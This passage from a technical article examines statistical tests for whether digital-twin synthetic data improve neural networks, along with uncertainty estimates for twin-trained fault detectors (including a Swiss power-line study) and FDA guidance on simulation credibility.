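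Real samples are less regular. If each answer is simply right or wrong, δ is 1 when the twin data correct a mistake, 0 when they cause one and 0.5 when they make no difference. Suppose they correct the answer on 25% of samples and spoil it on 5%. The average δ is still 0.6, but the test now needs about 45 samples, because a loss halves the wealth while a win raises it by only 50%. If they correct 40% and spoil 20%, the test needs about 127 samples, or 88 with a smaller bet of μ = ⅔. In all these examples, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points. A gain of two points, with 12% corrected and 10% spoilt, would take about 3,300 samples to confirm, even with the best μ. A small set of measurements can therefore confirm only a large benefit.

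### Why stopping early is safe

Checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate. With ten equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the rate is about 19%.

The betting test avoids this because the bet is at best fair when the twin data do not help. The average δ is then at most 0.5, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next sample is no higher than the present wealth, and no rule for when to quit can raise the expected final wealth above 1. If the wealth reached 20 in more than 5% of such cases, a gambler who quit at 20 would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the engineer checks the wealth.

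The engineer has to set μ before seeing each sample, though earlier samples can guide the choice. The samples must also not have been used to train either network or to calibrate the twin. The guarantee covers only the two networks being compared. Training involves chance, so a second pair trained on the same data might give a different result.

### A faster test and its price

Tao and colleagues' own test instead reverses the signs of some of the differences in loss at random. If the twin data make no difference on average, and a difference of any given size is equally likely to favour either network, the resulting data should be as plausible as the original. The engineer repeats the random reversal many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the one observed.

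Suppose the network trained with twin data does better on all five fresh samples. There are 32 ways to assign signs to the five differences, and only one gives an average as large as the observed one. If the twin data made no difference, the probability of such a result would be 1/32, or about 3%, so five samples are enough for significance at the 5% level.

Tao and colleagues also turned the sign-flip test into a bet, so that the engineer can stop early or collect more data. The gambler bets on each random reversal and wins if it gives a smaller average than the observed one. If the gambler's wealth falls to half of what it was at the start of a batch of samples, the engineer abandons that batch and draws a larger one, and the remaining wealth carries over. Because every batch is new, the game stays fair and the limit on false positives still applies.

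However, that limit applies only to a narrow case, because Tao and colleagues assume that twin data cannot do harm on average and that useless twin data produce symmetric differences. Either assumption could be wrong for a twin. Suppose the twin data lower the loss by 0.1 on nine samples in ten and raise it by 1 on the tenth, perhaps because it comes from a rare condition that the twin simulates badly. On average, the twin data then raise the loss by 0.01. Yet there is a 59% chance that five samples will all show a lower loss with the twin data and pass the test, and with 16 samples the chance is still 19%. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the networks differ, but it does not prove that the twin data improve the network.

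### Three experiments

Tao and colleagues tried both tests on three tasks, with α = 0.1. In the first, they trained a simple classifier on 100 real examples, with or without 50 synthetic ones whose inputs and labels were slightly wrong. In the second, a network learned to share bandwidth among three classes of data packets. Its twin's arrival rates and deadlines were each off by up to half the true value.

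The third task was to predict maps of radio signal strength from building heights and the position of a base station. The networks trained on 64 accurate maps, with or without 192 rougher ones from a ray tracer that followed far fewer rays and reflections. Tao and colleagues made 196 sets of the rougher maps with different settings and judged them by the squared error in signal strength and by how well the predicted area of good coverage overlapped the true one.

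| Task | Sets of synthetic data that helped | Share of these found by the sign-flip test | Share found by the bet on average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 573 of 1,000 | Over 50% after 500 samples | Over 50% only after more than 1,000 |
| Packet scheduling | 99 of 200 | 66% after 16 episodes, 78% after an average of 88 | Almost none after 16, 72% after an average of 144 |
| Radio maps, squared error | 123 of 196 | 46% after 50 maps, 51% after an average of 227 | 3% after 400 |
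| Radio maps, coverage area | 93 of 196 | 92% after an average of 40 maps | 96% after an average of 40 |

The sign-flip test was much faster in the first three rows. Its false-positive rate stayed below 10% even when Tao and colleagues counted harmful data as useless, reaching 9.6% for the squared error of the radio maps. Tests with a sample size fixed in advance found a similar or larger share of the useful sets, but they do not let the engineer collect more data if the first result is unclear.

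The last row is the most useful for an engineer choosing between the tests. The bet on average loss did badly on squared error because it needs an upper limit on the loss. A few very large errors raise that limit, and then most samples barely move δ from 0.5. Coverage error cannot exceed 1, and with that measure the bet worked as well as the sign-flip test without needing the sign-flip test's doubtful assumptions. An engineer who can choose a loss with a natural upper limit therefore has little reason to accept those assumptions.

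Whether a twin's data help also depends on the choice of loss. At least 30 of the 123 sets that reduced the squared error did not improve the predicted coverage area, so the test should use the measure that matters in operation.

Even the faster test can require too many real samples when real data are scarce. In the classification task, it used an average of 1,024 fresh real samples when the synthetic data did help, about ten times the size of the real training set, and still missed nearly 40% of the useful sets. Someone with that many real samples would probably do better to train on most of them. The packet experiment is more encouraging, since 16 episodes were often enough. But the "real" data in all three experiments also came from simulations, so the results show how the tests behave, not how often a twin of a physical machine helps.

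### Ten twins of one power line

Both tests need a correct label for every sample, but after deployment the network receives inputs without labels, and the engineer may not learn for months whether an alarm was justified. One possible warning sign is the network's uncertainty, which might rise when an input is unlike anything the twin produced.

In *Uncertainty-aware deep learning for digital twin-driven monitoring*, Das, Gjorgiev and Sansavini (2023) studied this idea on a 220 kV power line in Switzerland. The line is 26.5 km long and has 26 segments of different ages. They had measurements of the current at both ends, all from healthy operation, and wanted a network that could detect damaged insulation and identify the affected segment.

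They calibrated a physics-based model to the healthy measurements, then imitated faults by multiplying one segment's capacitance by 2 to 10. The calibration program searched partly at random, so they ran it ten times and obtained ten sets of parameters. Each resulting twin produced 15,000 recordings.

Networks trained on the first twin identified the right condition in 79 to 98% of new recordings from that twin, depending on the network's design. On recordings from any of the other nine twins, they were right 3% of the time, about as often as guessing among the 27 conditions. All ten twins represented the same line and were based on the same measurements of the healthy line, so choosing any one of them for training would have been risky.

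The most successful alternative used networks that received two numbers for each reading: its average over several twins and its variance between them. Each layer then calculated an average and a variance for the next layer. After training on seven twins, these networks were still right more than 85% of the time on data from the other three.

That result is weaker than it looks because the test inputs were also averages, taken over the three remaining twins. Plain networks trained on the average of all ten twins did about as well as the ones that tracked variance, which suggests that averaging accounted for most of the gain. A real line would supply only its own signal. Das and colleagues suggest dividing a longer measurement into parts to obtain an average and a variance. This would reduce the noise, but it cannot remove the difference between that line and the average twin, because the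 line's parameters are the same in every part.

### Did the uncertainty give a warning?

The variance in the networks' output rose sharply where the simulated faults began. Das and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the networks had detected the twin's weaker basis for simulating faults, since the team had calibrated the twin only on healthy data. Another explanation is that faults are harder to classify, because a healthy line is a single class while a fault could be in any of 26 segments. The rise also remained when the networks received the same fixed variance for every input, so it did not depend on how much the twins differed on each signal.

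They also estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, repeats the prediction many times and measures how much the answers vary. The method is meant to show what a network has failed to learn from limited data, but in the example they show, the variation had no clear pattern. A third kind of network, trained to predict its own variance, was right on only 4% of recordings from other twins, and its variance showed no useful pattern either.

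The study therefore shows how badly a network can fail when it trains on a single calibration, but not that uncertainty would reveal the failure. Das and colleagues do not report whether the variance was higher on the recordings from other twins that the networks got wrong, and they had no real faults to test. As with the Bayesian twins, disagreement among the ten cannot reveal physics that all of them leave out.

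### Confidence when the data change

Later studies of other networks give mixed results. A network can recognize unfamiliar inputs well but its own mistakes poorly. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compared methods for diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound after a change in conditions, with two of the six health states left out of training. The method best at picking out the unfamiliar states ranked them above familiar ones 81% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The same method was the worst at picking out its own errors, at 60%.

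*TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters from their signals, likewise notes that a network isn't necessarily wrong about a signal just because the signal is unlike its training data. A real motor may have a hum that its twin lacks, for example, without the hum affecting the diagnosis. Conversely, a network trained on a twin that mislabels faults can be confidently wrong about signals that closely resemble its training data.

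Small changes are also hard to detect. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well seven methods detected noise, blur and other damage added to photographs. They scored between 55 and 59 on the mildest damage and between 70 and 80 on the most severe. Guessing would score about 50 if damaged and undamaged photographs were equally common. A calibrated twin is more likely to be slightly wrong than very wrong, so its errors may be the kind these methods detect least well.

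*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found that a network's uncertainty can still indicate where it is wrong after its accuracy has collapsed. Under strong blur and noise, the score of a network that outlines regions in images fell from 0.76 to 0.19, but its uncertainty was still higher for wrong pixels than for right ones 66% of the time, down from 77%. This helped little in practice, because most pixels were wrong and the uncertainty was not precise enough to pick out the correct ones efficiently. The study recommends tracking the average uncertainty and checking, on a small labelled sample, whether uncertainty still predicts errors.

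This advice also makes sense for twin-trained networks, but the second check needs real labels, which are scarce. Without them, a rise in average uncertainty is a reason to inspect the machine or recalibrate the twin, but low uncertainty should not count as evidence that the network is right. The engineer can also save the flagged recordings for later fine-tuning, as Das and colleagues suggest.

### Why matching signals do not settle the question

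A high correlation between simulated and real signals, which can be measured without labels, does not show that the twin reproduces a fault's signature. Suppose the signature carries 1% of a signal's power and the twin reproduces everything else. The correlation is then √0.99, or about 0.995. Xia and colleagues' simulated motor currents had slightly lower correlations than this, so a twin that lacked the fault signature altogether could match real signals more closely than theirs did.

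A poor match can also be harmless. The low-compute radio maps were made by tracing at most one ray for every 10,000 in the accurate maps, and they often had large blank areas, yet nearly two thirds of the sets reduced the squared error. The retailer's simulator explained only 24% of the variation in orders for individual products, but a forecaster trained on its data did better than one trained on old real records. Teams in the UrbanTwin challenge raised their realism score without making any car or pedestrian more realistic.

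Comparing signals is still a useful way to find errors in the twin, but it cannot replace a comparison of trained networks.

### What to do when no real fault is available

Healthy recordings allow a partial test because they can reveal false alarms. If a detector raises no alarms on 61 independent healthy recordings, as many as there were for the disconnector, the engineer can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 4.8%. For a machine checked once a day, that could still mean 17 false alarms a year. Lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 recordings without a false alarm. They should cover different seasons and loads, because 299 recordings from one cold week would mostly repeat the same evidence.

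The power-line study suggests another test that needs no real faults. An engineer can calibrate the twin several times, train the network on data from some of the calibrated versions, and test it separately on data from each of the others, including simulated faults. A network that fails this test is unlikely to work on the real machine. Passing shows that it can handle the uncertainty that calibration left in the parameters, though perhaps not physics missing from the twin. A test on a second simulator with different equations would be harder to pass and more informative.

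Engineers can test the network on the machine itself by introducing faults on purpose, known as seeded faults. These should be mild and reversible, like the weights on the disconnector's arms. Before introducing one, the engineer should freeze the network and its alarm threshold and use the twin to predict how the signal will change. If the prediction is wrong, the test has exposed an error in the twin, even if the alarm goes off. If it is right, that supports the twin for faults that act through the same parameter, but is little evidence about other faults. Detecting ten out of ten seeded faults would give 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 74%, and only for faults of that kind.

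Operators have to limit how they use the network because of what remains untested. They could let it bring inspections forward but never postpone them, so that a missed fault does no more harm than it would have without the network. These inspections would also supply labelled recordings, which could eventually allow a proper comparison. The network could also be designed to withhold some diagnoses. *An uncertainty-informed framework for trustworthy fault diagnosis in safety-critical applications* proposes a fault classifier that makes a diagnosis only when the estimated risk is tolerable. This approach is only as reliable as its uncertainty estimate, so operators should use it in addition to regular inspections.

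*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists as final guidance, likewise calls for stronger evidence when a decision relies heavily on a model and when a wrong decision could do serious harm. It covers physics-based models, including those inside hybrid systems, but not stand-alone machine learning. In a 2024 webinar on the guidance, the FDA gave training a machine-learning algorithm on a physics-based model's results as an example of a hybrid, and advised companies to assess the two parts separately as far as possible. The guidance therefore applies to the simulator that generates the data, but does not settle whether those data are suitable for training a network. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a draft and not binding, deals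 with training and test data directly. According to the text reproduced by Innolitics, companies that use synthetic data should explain how they generated them and why they are fit for purpose, and should keep test data independent of training data. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FDA made finalizing the draft one of its top priorities for the following 12 months.
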